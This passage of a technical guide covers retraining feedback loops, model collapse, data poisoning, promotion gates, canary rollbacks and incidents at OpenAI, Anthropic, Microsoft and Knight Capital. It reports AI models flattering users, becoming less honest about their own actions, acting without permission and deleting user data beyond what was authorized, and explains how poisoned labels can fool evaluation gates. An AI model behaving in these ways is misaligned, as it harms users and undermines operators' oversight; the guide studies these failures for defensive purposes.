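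Suppose the areas have the same crime rate and the urn starts with one ball of each color. The first recorded crime is equally likely to be in either area. If it is in A, the urn then holds two red balls and one black, so the second recorded crime is in A with probability 2/3. After two recorded crimes, the urn is equally likely to hold three red balls and one black, two of each, or one red and three black. Every possible split remains equally likely after any number of recorded crimes. In the long run, the share of visits to A is therefore equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 1. There is a one-in-five chance that one area gets more than 90% of the visits, even though the two have the same crime rate.

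Starting with more balls reduces the role of luck, but it makes any bias in the starting records permanent. With 60 red balls and 40 black, the share of visits to A settles at 60%, give or take 5 points, and further patrols don't move it toward 50%.

The result is more extreme if the crime rates differ at all. Ensign and colleagues prove that if the officer finds crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, the share of visits to B eventually approaches 100%. Dividing visits in proportion to crime would give B about 52%. But the shift toward B can take a very long time. If we ignore chance, the number of black balls grows as the 1.1th power of the number of red ones. To get from an even split to 90% black, the number of red balls would have to grow by a factor of 9^10, or about 3.5 billion. Over any realistic period, early luck would affect the split far more than a one-point difference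 in crime rates.

With larger differences, the loop is fast enough to matter. In a simulation based on drug-crime estimates for two areas of Oakland, California, one area had 56.7% of the crime but ended up with all the patrols within 1,000 days. After each simulated day, every ball had a 1% chance of disappearing, which imitates training on a window of recent data. Ensign and colleagues report similar results without this step. Another drawback of the sliding window is that it should speed up the loop, because each new ball counts for more when there are fewer old ones.

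Residents' crime reports do not depend on where the officer goes, so including them weakens the feedback loop. If reported and discovered crimes have equal weight, the paper's formula gives the same Oakland area about 60% of the patrols, which is still too high but much closer to the right share.

Ensign and colleagues correct the records of discovered crimes by discarding a larger share from the places that the police visit more. Suppose the officer spends 900 days in A and 100 in B and finds a crime on 10% of visits to each. The records then show 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. If the program discards 90% of the records from A and 10% of those from B, 9 remain from each, which reflects the equal crime rates. The remedy assumes that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go, and Ensign and colleagues warn that it may fail otherwise.

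The bank cannot correct its data this way for payments that nobody checks. The random sample suggested earlier for measuring the error rate would also help, because it supplies training data that the model had no part in selecting.

### Predictions that change the outcome

In the urn model, the crime rate stays the same and only the records are distorted. In other cases, a prediction changes the outcome itself. A bank that expects a borrower to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) uses this example and works out when repeated retraining converges on a stable model.

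Suppose 4% of a group of borrowers would default if the bank charged them nothing extra for risk. Each percentage point in the bank's default forecast raises interest rates enough to add half a point to the default rate. If the bank forecasts 4%, then 6% default. It retrains its model and forecasts 6%, and 7% default. With further retraining, the forecast rises to 7%, then 7.5%, and approaches 8%, where it matches the outcome. But if each point in the forecast added 1.2 points to the default rate, the forecast would rise from 4% to 8.8%, 14.6% and 21.5%, and keep rising until almost everyone defaulted or the bank stopped lending.

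For the general case, let θ be the model's parameters and D(θ) the data that result when that model is in use. Each retraining chooses the parameters with the lowest expected loss on the data that the previous model produced. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this process converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε is the most that the data can shift when the parameters change by one unit. γ measures how sharply the loss curves upward around its lowest point, and so how firmly the data determine the best model. β measures how quickly the slope of the loss changes when the parameters or the data change. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, where β/γ is how much the best model can shift when the data change. If εβ/γ is below 1, the changes get smaller with each retraining. In the lending example, with squared error as the loss, γ equals β,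 so ε must be below 1, which is true for a response of half a point but not for one of 1.2 points.

The guarantee requires a loss that is smooth and strongly curved, and data that change little enough in response to the model. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge. In one counterexample, the outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is at least 1/2 and 1 otherwise, so the retrained forecast switches between 0 and 1 forever. *Performative Prediction* (2020) states the guarantee with these limits, as does a later survey, *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026). The loss of a neural network generally lacks the required curvature, so the guarantee does not cover an operator who keeps retraining one, though the process may still converge.

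A drift trigger can make matters worse if each new model shifts the data enough to set off the drift test. Every deployment then leads to another retraining, and the operator may mistake the model's effects for changes in the outside world.

One defence is to train on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) shows that this converges for a broader class of problems than training on the latest data alone. For example, suppose drivers avoid a road when the forecast is for heavy traffic, so that the traffic is 22 minus 1.2 times the forecast. A forecast of 10 would come true. If the first forecast is 11 and each new forecast equals the latest outcome, the next ones are 8.8, 11.4, 8.3 and 12.1, and the swings keep growing. If each new forecast is the average of all outcomes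 so far, the next ones are 8.8, 10.1 and 10.0. In the lending example with a response of 1.2, averaging would slow the rise but not stop it, because the outcome there always exceeds the forecast.

A stable model also need not be a good one. When the lending model settles at 8%, its forecast is exactly right and retraining no longer changes it. Yet half of the defaults are due to the interest rates that the bank set because of its own forecast. Perdomo and colleagues distinguish the stable model from the optimal one, which has the lowest loss on the data that it itself produces. They prove that the two are close together when the feedback is weak and the loss is suitably curved. Even the optimal model is optimal only for the chosen loss, and a bank that measures forecasting error alone is not counting the extra defaults. (The EU's AI Act has a rule on feedback loops, which a later section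 covers.)

### Training on the output of earlier models

Text generated by a language model can degrade the data used to train its successor. An operator that regularly retrains on new web pages, or on logs of its own service, is likely to collect a growing amount of machine-written text. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, call the decline in model quality that can follow "model collapse".

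Sampling error alone can make models lose information when each is trained on the previous one's output. Suppose a fact appears in one sentence out of 1,000, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes 1,000 sentences to train the next model. The probability that none of them contains the fact is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If that happens, no later model can learn the fact from this chain of data. A fact that appears in one sentence out of ten will almost certainly be included. Rare material therefore disappears first, which Shumailov and colleagues call early collapse. In late collapse, the output resembles the original data very little and is often much less varied.

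They tested this with a language model of 125 million parameters. They trained it on Wikipedia text, used it to write a dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that dataset, and continued for nine generations. They then measured each model's perplexity on real Wikipedia text, where lower is better. The model trained on real text scored 34, which means that predicting each word was roughly as hard as picking from 34 equally likely words. When later generations were trained on none of the original text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When a random 10% of the original text stayed in the training data, quality fell only slightly.

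#### The case for keeping old data

Most operators don't delete all their old data before each retraining. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the data with accumulating them. They trained series of small language models on simple children's stories. The models got steadily worse when each generation's output replaced the previous data. When the output was simply added to the existing data, the error stayed the same or fell. Giving the models an equally large amount of purely synthetic text still made them worse, though more slowly, so the larger quantity of data doesn't explain the result. (The "real" stories in this experiment were themselves the work of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.)

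The paper explains the difference with a simple linear model in which each round of training adds some random error. If new data replace the old, each round adds one unit of squared error, which makes 10 units after ten rounds. If data accumulate, the data from round i make up only 1/i of the total, so that round adds 1/i² units. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … is about 1.55 after ten rounds and never exceeds 1.65.

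In the terms of the previous section, a sliding window replaces data, while full-history retraining accumulates it. This is a strong argument for keeping the history when text may come from earlier models. Even with accumulation, though, the error rose slowly in an experiment with generated faces, and the later pictures no longer seemed to include details such as glasses.

#### Where the dispute stands

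Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Strong Model Collapse*. In the regression problem they studied, a larger training set can stop improving the model when as little as 1% of the data is synthetic. The two findings are compatible because Gerstgrasser and colleagues count a model as collapsed only if its error keeps growing from one generation to the next, and an error that has stopped growing may still not fall.

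In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. They expect no catastrophic decline in models trained on a growing mixture of real and synthetic data. They calculate that, under the simplest model in Shumailov's work, developers could train trillions of models on web-sized datasets before noticing the start of total collapse. But they expect rare material to disappear, at an unknown rate, and much of the harm to fall on particular subgroups. Two of the four authors also worked on the accumulation study, so *Position* is not an independent assessment of that study.

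The largest experiments since then cover only one round of training. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained over 1,000 language models. With larger amounts of data, models trained on one third rephrased web text and two thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on ordinary web text alone. Models trained on a mixture with two thirds machine-written "textbooks" did worse than those trained on web text alone. *It's All Training* (2026) reports that small models trained entirely on synthetic text derived from Wikipedia articles are competitive with other models of similar size, but do much worse on tests that reward broad knowledge of the web.

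In both studies, synthetic text worked well when it restated real documents. This fits the standard advice to keep including real human data, as given in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). It is still unclear how much rare material is lost over many rounds when the real data are kept. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) cites several studies in which accumulating data prevented complete collapse, and another in which feedback loops disproportionately harmed minority groups.

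An operator may also not know how much of its new text is synthetic. According to *SynthSentry* (2026), the earlier experiments on collapse offer no procedure for deciding whether an unlabelled collection of text is contaminated. The safest course is to keep an archive of text of known origin and include it in every retraining.

### Deliberately corrupted data

People who know how a model uses their data may deliberately change that data. Perdomo and colleagues simulate loan applicants who adjust their details to look more creditworthy, and show that retraining can cope with this if the applicants' response to the model is weak enough. These applicants only want a better score for themselves, whereas in data poisoning an attacker plants records in the training data so that the next model makes mistakes that suit the attacker. For example, a fraudster may want a bank to record some fraudulent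 payments as genuine, so that its next model lets similar payments through.

Automatic retraining makes it easier to poison a model's training data. The attacker needs no access to the model, because the pipeline collects the records and trains on them without anyone checking them. If a drift test triggers retraining, someone who can shift the inputs may also be able to influence when it happens. A failed attempt may not set the attacker back much, since the model will soon be retrained again.

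The bank can limit how much any one source contributes. If one merchant supplies 5,000 of 100,000 training payments, a cap of 100 payments per merchant would cut its share from 5% to about 0.1%. A cap does little against an attacker who controls many accounts. Holding new records back for some weeks also helps, because it gives cardholders time to dispute payments that first looked genuine.

The bank should also record which data it used to train each version of the model. If it discovers planted records, it can remove them and retrain from a version that never used them. Continuing from the current version might preserve some of what the model learned from the bad data.

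### The promotion gate

To build a promotion gate, the bank first sets aside labelled payments that it does not use to train the new model. These should be more recent than the training data. If the bank picked them at random from the same weeks, the model could do well by recognising fraud campaigns it was trained on, and its score would be a poor guide to how it will handle next month's fraud.

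The bank then runs the new model and the one in service on the same payments. It compares them only where they disagree, because cases where both are right or both are wrong don't show which is better. Suppose the models disagree on 100 of 2,000 payments, and the new one is right on 60 of these. If the models were equally good, the new one would do at least this well by chance about 3% of the time. That is fairly good evidence of an improvement, but it is weaker if the bank retrains and tests every week, because each test is another chance for a lucky result.

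An overall improvement can hide a serious decline for one group of customers. Suppose 5% of payments come from people travelling abroad, and the old model is wrong on 4% of payments in every group. The new model is wrong on 3.5% of payments at home and 10% of those abroad. Its overall error rate is 0.95 × 3.5% + 0.05 × 10% ≈ 3.8%, so the new model passes a test of average error while making two and a half times as many mistakes for travellers. Schaeffer and colleagues make the same point about generative models, whose average error can stay stable while rare cases get worse.

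The bank therefore needs a separate limit for each important group, and enough test cases from each group to apply it. A test set of 2,000 payments would contain only about 100 from travellers, and the old model would be expected to make 4 mistakes on them and the new one 10. The bank should include extra payments from small groups in the test set, then weight them correctly when it calculates the overall error rate.

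The bank can also miss a gradual decline if it compares each model only with its predecessor. Many gates let a new model through if it is only slightly worse, because test results are noisy. If the tolerance is half a percentage point and every monthly retraining uses all of it, the error rate rises by 6 points in a year even though every model passes. The bank can prevent this by also comparing each new model with a fixed earlier version.

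Finally, a person approves the release. That person should see the results for each group, examples of payments on which the two models disagree, and any unusual changes in the training data. An approver who sees only a "pass" has no basis for a separate judgment. Cloudflare's feature file is rebuilt every five minutes, or 288 times a day, which is too often for a person to approve each version. Systems updated this frequently have to rely on automatic checks and on releasing each update to a small share of traffic first.

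### Why a gate can pass a bad model

All these steps depend on correct test labels. Suppose the bank tests on 1,000 recent payments, 20 of which belong to a new kind of fraud that the records wrongly show as genuine. The new model has trained on many payments with the same wrong label and blocks none of the 20. The old model blocks 12. On the other 980 payments, each model makes 30 mistakes. The test counts the old model's 12 correct blocks as mistakes, so it records 42 mistakes for the old model and 30 for the new one.

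| | Mistakes according to the records | Actual mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 30 + 12 = 42 | 30 + 8 = 38 |
| New model | 30 + 0 = 30 | 30 + 20 = 50 |

The gate counts the old model's 12 correct blocks as false alarms. The new model therefore appears to make 12 fewer mistakes than the old one when it actually makes 12 more, so the bank promotes it. A larger test set from the same records would only make the wrong result look more certain.

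Wrong labels affect the gate in the same way whether an attacker caused them or the bank missed the fraud. Feedback has the same effect. If a policing program sends every patrol to one area, all newly discovered crime will be in that area, as the program predicted. A stable model, as Perdomo and colleagues define it, has the lowest possible loss on the data that it produces, so no other model can do better at a gate that uses those data. Shumailov and colleagues could see the decline in models trained on machine-written text because they tested every generation on the original Wikipedia text. Over the generations, the models increasingly wrote text that the first model could easily predict, so a test on generated text could have made them look better.

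The bank therefore needs a test set from outside the pipeline that supplies the training data. It could use part of the random sample that investigators check, if they label that part without seeing the model's scores and the bank never uses it for training. Storing the two sets separately also reduces the chance that one software fault or attacker will affect both.

An independent test set goes out of date, however. If fraudsters change their methods, a model that has correctly adapted may do worse on last year's payments. The bank could keep an old set and add a new random sample every month. If the new model does better on the new sample but worse on the old set, it may have adapted to a real change or lost something useful. A person's judgment is most valuable in this case, because the test results alone aren't enough to tell which happened.

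The bank can also test the gate by training a model on deliberately mislabelled payments and checking that the gate rejects it. Even a gate that passes this check can detect only the faults its tests measure. OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025, which the next section covers, did well in the company's tests, but OpenAI had to withdraw it after release.

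## When to roll back: comparing a new model with the old one

A promotion gate tests a new model on stored data, but some faults appear only on live traffic. Uber explains in its account of the safeguards it introduced in 2025 that the data may have drifted, or the model may work badly with the systems around it. At Uber's scale, even a small decline in performance can affect many people within minutes. Operators therefore keep the old model ready while they try the new one on live requests, and switch all traffic back if the new one does worse.

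### Shadow tests

In a shadow test, the operator copies live requests to the new model but sends out only the old model's answers, so no customers are exposed to the new model. The bank, for example, could have both models score every payment but use only the old model's score to decide which to block. The bank would soon know how long each model takes, how many payments each would block, and which payments they disagree on.

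Amazon SageMaker, the AWS service for training and running models, offers tests that compare a new model with the old one. According to AWS's *New for Amazon SageMaker*, a live dashboard shows measures such as error rate and latency (how long the model takes to respond). An operator who decides to promote the new model can release it gradually, with automatic rollback.

A shadow test can't show how people react to the new model, because users don't see its answers. If the old model blocks a payment that the new one would have allowed, no cardholder will dispute that payment, so the bank doesn't learn which model was right. In a chat, the user's second message responds to the old model's first answer, so the test covers single replies but not whole conversations. With an agent, the operator must keep the shadow copy from carrying out its actions, or a customer might get the same refund twice.

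### A canary release with automatic rollback

In a canary release, a small share of customers get the new model's answers, often 1% to 5% according to the software-architecture guide arc42. The operator compares the two versions for a fixed time, then either increases the share or sends everyone back to the old version.

The example in AWS's *Use canary traffic shifting* works as follows.

1. SageMaker starts a second group of servers, or fleet, with the new model.
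2. It switches on 30% of the new fleet's capacity and sends part of the traffic there.
3. It waits 10 minutes. If an alarm fires, it returns all traffic to the old fleet.
4. If no alarm fires, it moves all traffic to the new fleet.
5. It waits another 10 minutes, during which an alarm can still cause a rollback, and then deletes the old fleet.

The operator has to supply the alarms. AWS's *Auto-Rollback Configuration and Monitoring* gives an example alarm that averages the error rate over 10-minute periods and checks the two most recent periods. By default, both averages must exceed the threshold to trigger the alarm.

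These two examples do not work well together. The alarm needs up to 20 minutes of bad data, but the canary stage lasts only 10 minutes. A fault that begins when the canary stage does therefore can't trigger a rollback until every customer is using the new model. By the time the second bad period is complete, SageMaker is about to delete the old fleet. An operator could use one-minute periods or make the canary stage much longer, but a longer stage would also require raising the example's 30-minute limit on the whole deployment.

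The alarm also averages errors over both fleets. Suppose the canary handles 30% of requests and fails on 10% of them, while the old fleet fails on 1%. The average is 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 1% = 3.7%, so an alarm set at 5% does not go off. If the canary handled 1% of requests and failed on all of them, the average would rise only from 1% to about 2%.

Averaging over both fleets can also cause an unnecessary rollback. AWS warns that if the old fleet is already producing errors, they can set off the alarm and end the deployment. This could block a release meant to fix those errors.

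Two other settings in the example could keep the alarm from firing. The threshold is 1, so if the metric records 1 for an error and 0 for a success, its average can never exceed the threshold. The example also treats missing data as healthy, so the alarm may not fire if the new fleet breaks so badly that it stops reporting.

AWS's second example avoids the averaging problem by measuring latency on the new fleet alone. It uses two five-minute periods, which barely fit into the canary stage. Models that use features listed in AWS's *Exclusions*, such as containers from its marketplace, get none of this protection, because SageMaker moves all their traffic at once with no final waiting period.

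### How many requests a comparison needs

Suppose a service receives 1,000 requests an hour and the operator sends 1% of them to the canary, or 10 an hour. The old model fails on 1% of requests, a rate the operator knows well from long use. The operator wants an 80% chance of noticing if the new model fails on 2%, and accepts a 5% chance of seeing a difference where there is none. The number of canary requests needed is about

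n = (1.96 × √(0.01 × 0.99) + 0.84 × √(0.02 × 0.98))² / (0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 980.

At 10 requests an hour, this takes about four days. In SageMaker's 10-minute canary stage, the same canary would see one or two requests.

In the formula, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% chance of a false alarm and 0.84 to the 80% chance of detection. The square roots measure how much the count varies by chance at each failure rate. Among 980 requests, the old rate would produce about 10 failures and the new one about 20. If there are 16 or more, the operator concludes that the new model is worse. Smaller differences take much longer to detect. The operator would need about 3,500 requests, or 15 days, to detect a rise from 1% to 1.5%.

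A bigger canary detects a higher failure rate sooner but does not reduce the number of failures before detection. With a 10% canary, the operator would detect it in 10 hours instead of four days. In both cases the canary handles about 980 requests, and about 10 more fail than would have with the old model.

A small canary is more useful against severe faults. If the new model failed on half of its requests, there would be about a 95% chance that at least three of the first ten failed. At the old model's failure rate, three or more failures in ten requests would happen by chance in about one hour in 8,800, or about once a year. The operator could therefore act after an hour, when about five requests had failed instead of about 500.

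The calculation assumes that the old model's failure rate hasn't changed. If a cloud provider has an outage, both versions may fail more often, and the canary will look worse than the old model even if it isn't. *Designing feedback loops for progressive delivery* (Shamieh, Chen and colleagues, 2025) recommends comparing the canary with a baseline group to rule out such outside events. A baseline group as small as the canary makes the test slower, because chance affects the results of both groups. Each would need about 2,300 requests, which would take nearly ten days. Comparing the canary with all the traffic the old model handles at the same time avoids most of this delay.

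All these figures also assume that the operator sees each failure immediately. That is true of crashes and slow responses, but the bank won't know about most of the fraud its model missed until long after the canary release has ended.

### What repeated checks do to false alarms

Few operators would wait four days before looking at the results, but a test designed for a 5% false-alarm rate has that rate only if the operator runs it once. If two versions are equally good and the operator tests all the data so far at ten evenly spaced points, the chance of at least one "significant" difference is about 19%. In about half of these cases, the new version looks worse and the operator rolls it back unnecessarily.

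Testing each new hour of data separately is worse, because every test adds another chance of a false alarm. If that chance is 5% per test, the chance of at least one false alarm in 98 hours is 1 − 0.95^98, or more than 99%. An alarm that checks a new period every few minutes has the same problem, so it needs a much stricter threshold than a single test does.

A simple correction is to divide the 5% chance of a false alarm by the number of checks, so with ten checks, each test would allow 0.5%. The operator would then need about 1,580 requests to have the same chance of detection at the last check, which would take six and a half days instead of four.

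A better method is the sequential test that the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, which lets the operator check after every request. The operator keeps a score that starts at 1. Each failure doubles it, because a failure is twice as likely at a 2% failure rate as at 1%. Each success multiplies it by 0.98/0.99, or about 0.99. The operator rolls back if the score reaches 32 and accepts the new version if it falls to about 0.2. These limits give an 80% chance of detecting a 2% failure rate and at most about a 2.5% chance of a needless rollback.

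Five failures in a row would be enough for a rollback. The operator can check the results constantly, and the test takes on average roughly 650 requests if the new model fails on 2% of them and 470 if it fails on 1%, compared with 980 for the fixed test.

### Microsoft's Gandalf

The best-measured system of this kind comes from ordinary software. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes how Microsoft monitors updates to its Azure cloud. Azure had more than 300 rollouts a day, and about 45% of its clusters of machines received several updates in one day. When something broke, the hard part was working out which update, if any, had caused it.

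Gandalf first uses the past 30 days to forecast how often each kind of fault should occur, and looks for large deviations. Each fault then counts as a vote to blame the updates its machine received before it, with more weight on recent ones, and as a veto against blaming updates that arrived after it. Gandalf also checks whether the fault is concentrated on machines that were receiving the suspected update. A classifier trained on past cases then decides whether the damage is serious enough to stop the rollout. A fast analysis takes about five minutes. A slower one takes about three hours and covers a longer period, because some faults appeared more than 32 hours after an update.

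Li and colleagues report 155 critical failures caught in updates to the software that runs on customers' machines, with 92.4% precision and 100% recall. Their 100% recall means that no bad rollout caused a high-impact outage, so smaller faults may have gone undetected.

For the services that manage Azure, Gandalf's published precision is 94.9% and its published recall is 99.8%, measured over more than 1,200 regional deployments. Gandalf raised 39 alerts, 2 of them false, and missed 2 real faults. The precision is therefore 37/39, or 94.9%. But recall normally means the share of real faults that a system catches, which is also 37/39. The published 99.8% matches the share of all deployments in which Gandalf did not miss a fault. A recall of 95% is still very good, especially with false alarms on fewer than 0.2% of harmless deployments.

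These results come mostly from Microsoft employees assessing their own system and depended on continual advice from engineers. Without the weights that developers gave to new kinds of fault, recall fell by 73%. Microsoft later wrote that simple thresholds are impractical for Azure because conditions change constantly and there are too many kinds of fault.

Gandalf stops a rollout but leaves it to people to restore the old version, because it can misidentify which update is at fault. In one case, a faulty update deleted a folder, which caused no trouble until a later update tried to use the folder and failed. Gandalf identified the later update as the cause, so an automatic rollback would have removed the harmless update and kept the faulty one.

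People also made mistakes. When Gandalf stopped one update at an early stage, the team responsible insisted that the failures were unrelated to it, and the release manager asked to bypass the decision. Gandalf stopped the update again at the next stage, and the team then found that the update was at fault.

### Why language models are harder

Gandalf looks for crashes, restarts and failed requests, but a language model can give a bad answer without causing any of these, so the operator has to measure the quality of the answers. Two companies have described what happened when their measures were inadequate.

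#### OpenAI's flattering update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) recalls that ChatGPT supported a Reddit user's decision to stop taking a medicine. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users.

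OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed review. The offline tests looked good. In a comparison with a small number of users, much like a canary release, people seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and decided to trust the users' reactions.

Users' reactions were a poor check on the update because OpenAI had also used them in training. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believes weakened the main reward that had been limiting flattery. A model that learns to please users will tend to get good ratings from them. A rollback trigger based on ratings would not have fired, and the ratings would have supported a full release.

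Even a small direct test for flattery would probably have caught the problem. If the old model endorsed 10% of the obviously bad plans in a test and the new one endorsed 20%, about 200 prompts per model would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. OpenAI could also have treated its expert testers' doubts as grounds for delaying the release.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday, users' feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the old version, and it took about 24 hours to do so because a sudden switch could have caused new faults. Operators of a large service therefore can't assume that a rollback will take effect at once, but changing the prompt can reduce the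 harm in the meantime.

#### Anthropic's three bugs

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how three bugs in the software that runs its Claude models made some answers worse in August and September 2025. Restoring an earlier model would not have fixed the bugs, so the operator must also be able to undo changes to the software that runs the model.

The first bug sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It began on 5 August and affected 0.8% of requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic raised that share to 16% in the worst hour. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so a few users were affected much more than the average suggests.

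A monitor of overall quality would have had little chance of finding the bug at the start. Suppose answers normally fail 10% of the time and misrouted ones fail 20%. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall failure rate rises to 10.08%. The operator would need over a million graded answers to detect that increase reliably, but fewer than 100 if it graded answers from the wrong servers separately.

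The second bug occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third sometimes made the model overlook the most probable next token (a word or part of a word). Anthropic had released changes to small canary groups first, but its evaluations did not show the decline users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read. Users' complaints led Anthropic to investigate in late August, but at first it couldn't connect the complaints to particular changes.

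#### What has changed since

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even if user comparisons look good. It appears to have done so in September 2026. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI cancelled the release because the model had become less honest about what it had done and more likely to go ahead with tasks without asking permission.

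OpenAI still releases models that do worse on some tests. On 29 October 2026, it updated GPT-6 Luna, the model in the free version of ChatGPT, to give shorter and less flattering answers. According to Infobae, the new version made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six of OpenAI's measures. Its score on a set of health questions fell from 50.4 to 48.2, and on the harder questions from 27.2 to 22.8. The new version still made fewer factual errors than the August model.

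A trigger that compared the update with the 7 October version would have rolled it back for its factual errors, but one that compared it with the August model would have kept it. The operator therefore has to decide beforehand which version is the baseline and how much loss on one measure it will accept for a gain on another. OpenAI published most of the update's losses, so it presumably accepted them in exchange for a better tone.

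Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous tests on its live systems, but it missed another series of faults in spring 2026. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to the company's coding tool. The first reduced how much the model reasoned by default. The second was supposed to clear old reasoning once after an idle period but cleared it on every later turn, which made the model forgetful. The third added a length limit to the system prompt.

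The forgetfulness bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests, and the staff's own use of the product. Another experiment hid it in most sessions. Users again noticed the problems before Anthropic confirmed them. Fortune (2026) reported that several users had cancelled their subscriptions.

The table shows how long each fault lasted before the company fixed it or began a rollback, and a signal that would probably have revealed it sooner.

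| Fault | Days | Signal that would probably have fired |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | 3 | How often the old and new models endorse bad plans |
| Claude requests on the wrong servers | 30 | Quality of answers for each type of server |
| Stray Thai and Chinese characters | 8 | Characters from a script that the conversation doesn't use |
| Overlooked tokens (Claude Haiku 3.5) | 9 or 10 | Different results from the fast calculation and an exact one |
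| Less reasoning by default | 34 | Harder coding tasks at both settings |
| Forgotten reasoning | 15 | A test that resumes an idle session for several turns |
| Length limit in the prompt | 4 | A broad set of coding tests with and without the limit |

Signals for rolling back a model are much easier to choose after a fault has occurred. They have little in common, and an operator can't test for everything. Anthropic now plans to test every change to its coding tool's system prompt on each model separately, and to gradually release changes that might reduce quality, with a waiting period. For faults nobody has thought of, complaints may remain the best signal. An operator could connect complaints to releases by recording which model, prompt and server produced each answer, then comparing the complaint rates of the new and old versions.

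### How a rollback can do harm

A rollback removes everything in the new version, including any security fixes. In early 2018, Microsoft updated millions of Azure machines to protect them against the processor flaws Meltdown and Spectre. It set Gandalf, its system for monitoring updates, to catch as many faults as possible, even at the risk of more false alarms, because it had enough engineers to investigate every alert. If each alert had automatically restored the old software, a false alarm would have left machines open to attack again.

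An attacker might deliberately trigger a rollback to keep an old, vulnerable model in service. AWS's example alarm counts "client errors", which an attacker could produce by sending many malformed requests during the release. If the new version contains a security fix, it is safer for the alarm to pause the release and alert a person than to roll back automatically.

The old version may also be unable to use data the new one has written. arc42 warns that a canary and the stable version often share a database, and that incompatible changes by the canary can corrupt data the stable version reads. Suppose the bank's new model stores risk scores from 0 to 1,000 in each customer's record, while the old one expects scores from 0 to 100. After a rollback, the old model would read a low score of 90 out of 1,000 as a very high risk.

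Prompts can cause the same problem. Anthropic added the length limit to its coding tool along with a new model, Claude Opus 4.7, which tends to write at length. In later tests, the limit lowered the scores of both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6 by 3%. An operator that returned to Opus 4.6 but kept the new prompt would therefore get worse results than before. Operators should store the model, prompt, settings and serving software as one version and restore them together.

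An automatic system can also switch back and forth between versions. After a rollback the error rate returns to normal, which may cause a release pipeline to try the new version again. Each switch can interrupt users in the middle of a task. The operator can prevent repeated switching by blocking a withdrawn version until a person clears it. The trigger should also check that the old version is doing better before sending traffic to it, because a rollback won't help if an outside problem is making both fail.

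Rolling back an agent does not undo the damage it has already done. In July 2026, The Decoder's *OpenAI admits it "didn't get everything quite right" with ChatGPT Work launch* covered two reports that the model GPT-5.6 Sol had irreversibly deleted users' data without being told to. OpenAI had described a similar case in its safety documentation, in which a user authorized the model to delete three named virtual machines and it did not limit itself to those three. Only backups could restore such data. Even a short canary release of an agent can therefore do permanent harm, unless the operator withholds permission to delete until the release is complete.

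#### Knight Capital

The trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 in a software failure that a manual rollback made worse. The software was an ordinary program, not AI, that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to stock markets. This account comes from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), part of a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the findings.

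Knight was preparing for a new trading program at the New York Stock Exchange. Starting on 27 July, its staff installed new code on the eight servers that sent out orders, updating a few servers at a time. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once activated a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but never deleted it. In 2005, it had also moved the counter that Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete.

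The staged installation resembled a canary release in some ways, but it gave no warning because a canary tests only the code that live requests use, and the trading program did not start until 1 August. When the first flagged orders arrived that morning, seven servers handled them correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it could not detect when to stop.

While staff looked for the cause, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. The old code was still on those servers, and incoming orders still carried the flag, so these servers began to run Power Peg too. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. The SEC does not say how much of the loss came after the rollback.

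A rule that automatically restored the previous version when losses rose would have led to the same mistake sooner. The previous version was safe only as long as no order carried the flag, which Knight could have discovered by rehearsing the rollback with the new kind of order.

Stopping the system would have been much safer. Before the market opened, an internal program had sent 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit that Knight had not connected to any control that could block new orders. The SEC concluded that Knight's technical staff had also needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

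## From alert to stop decision at AI laboratories

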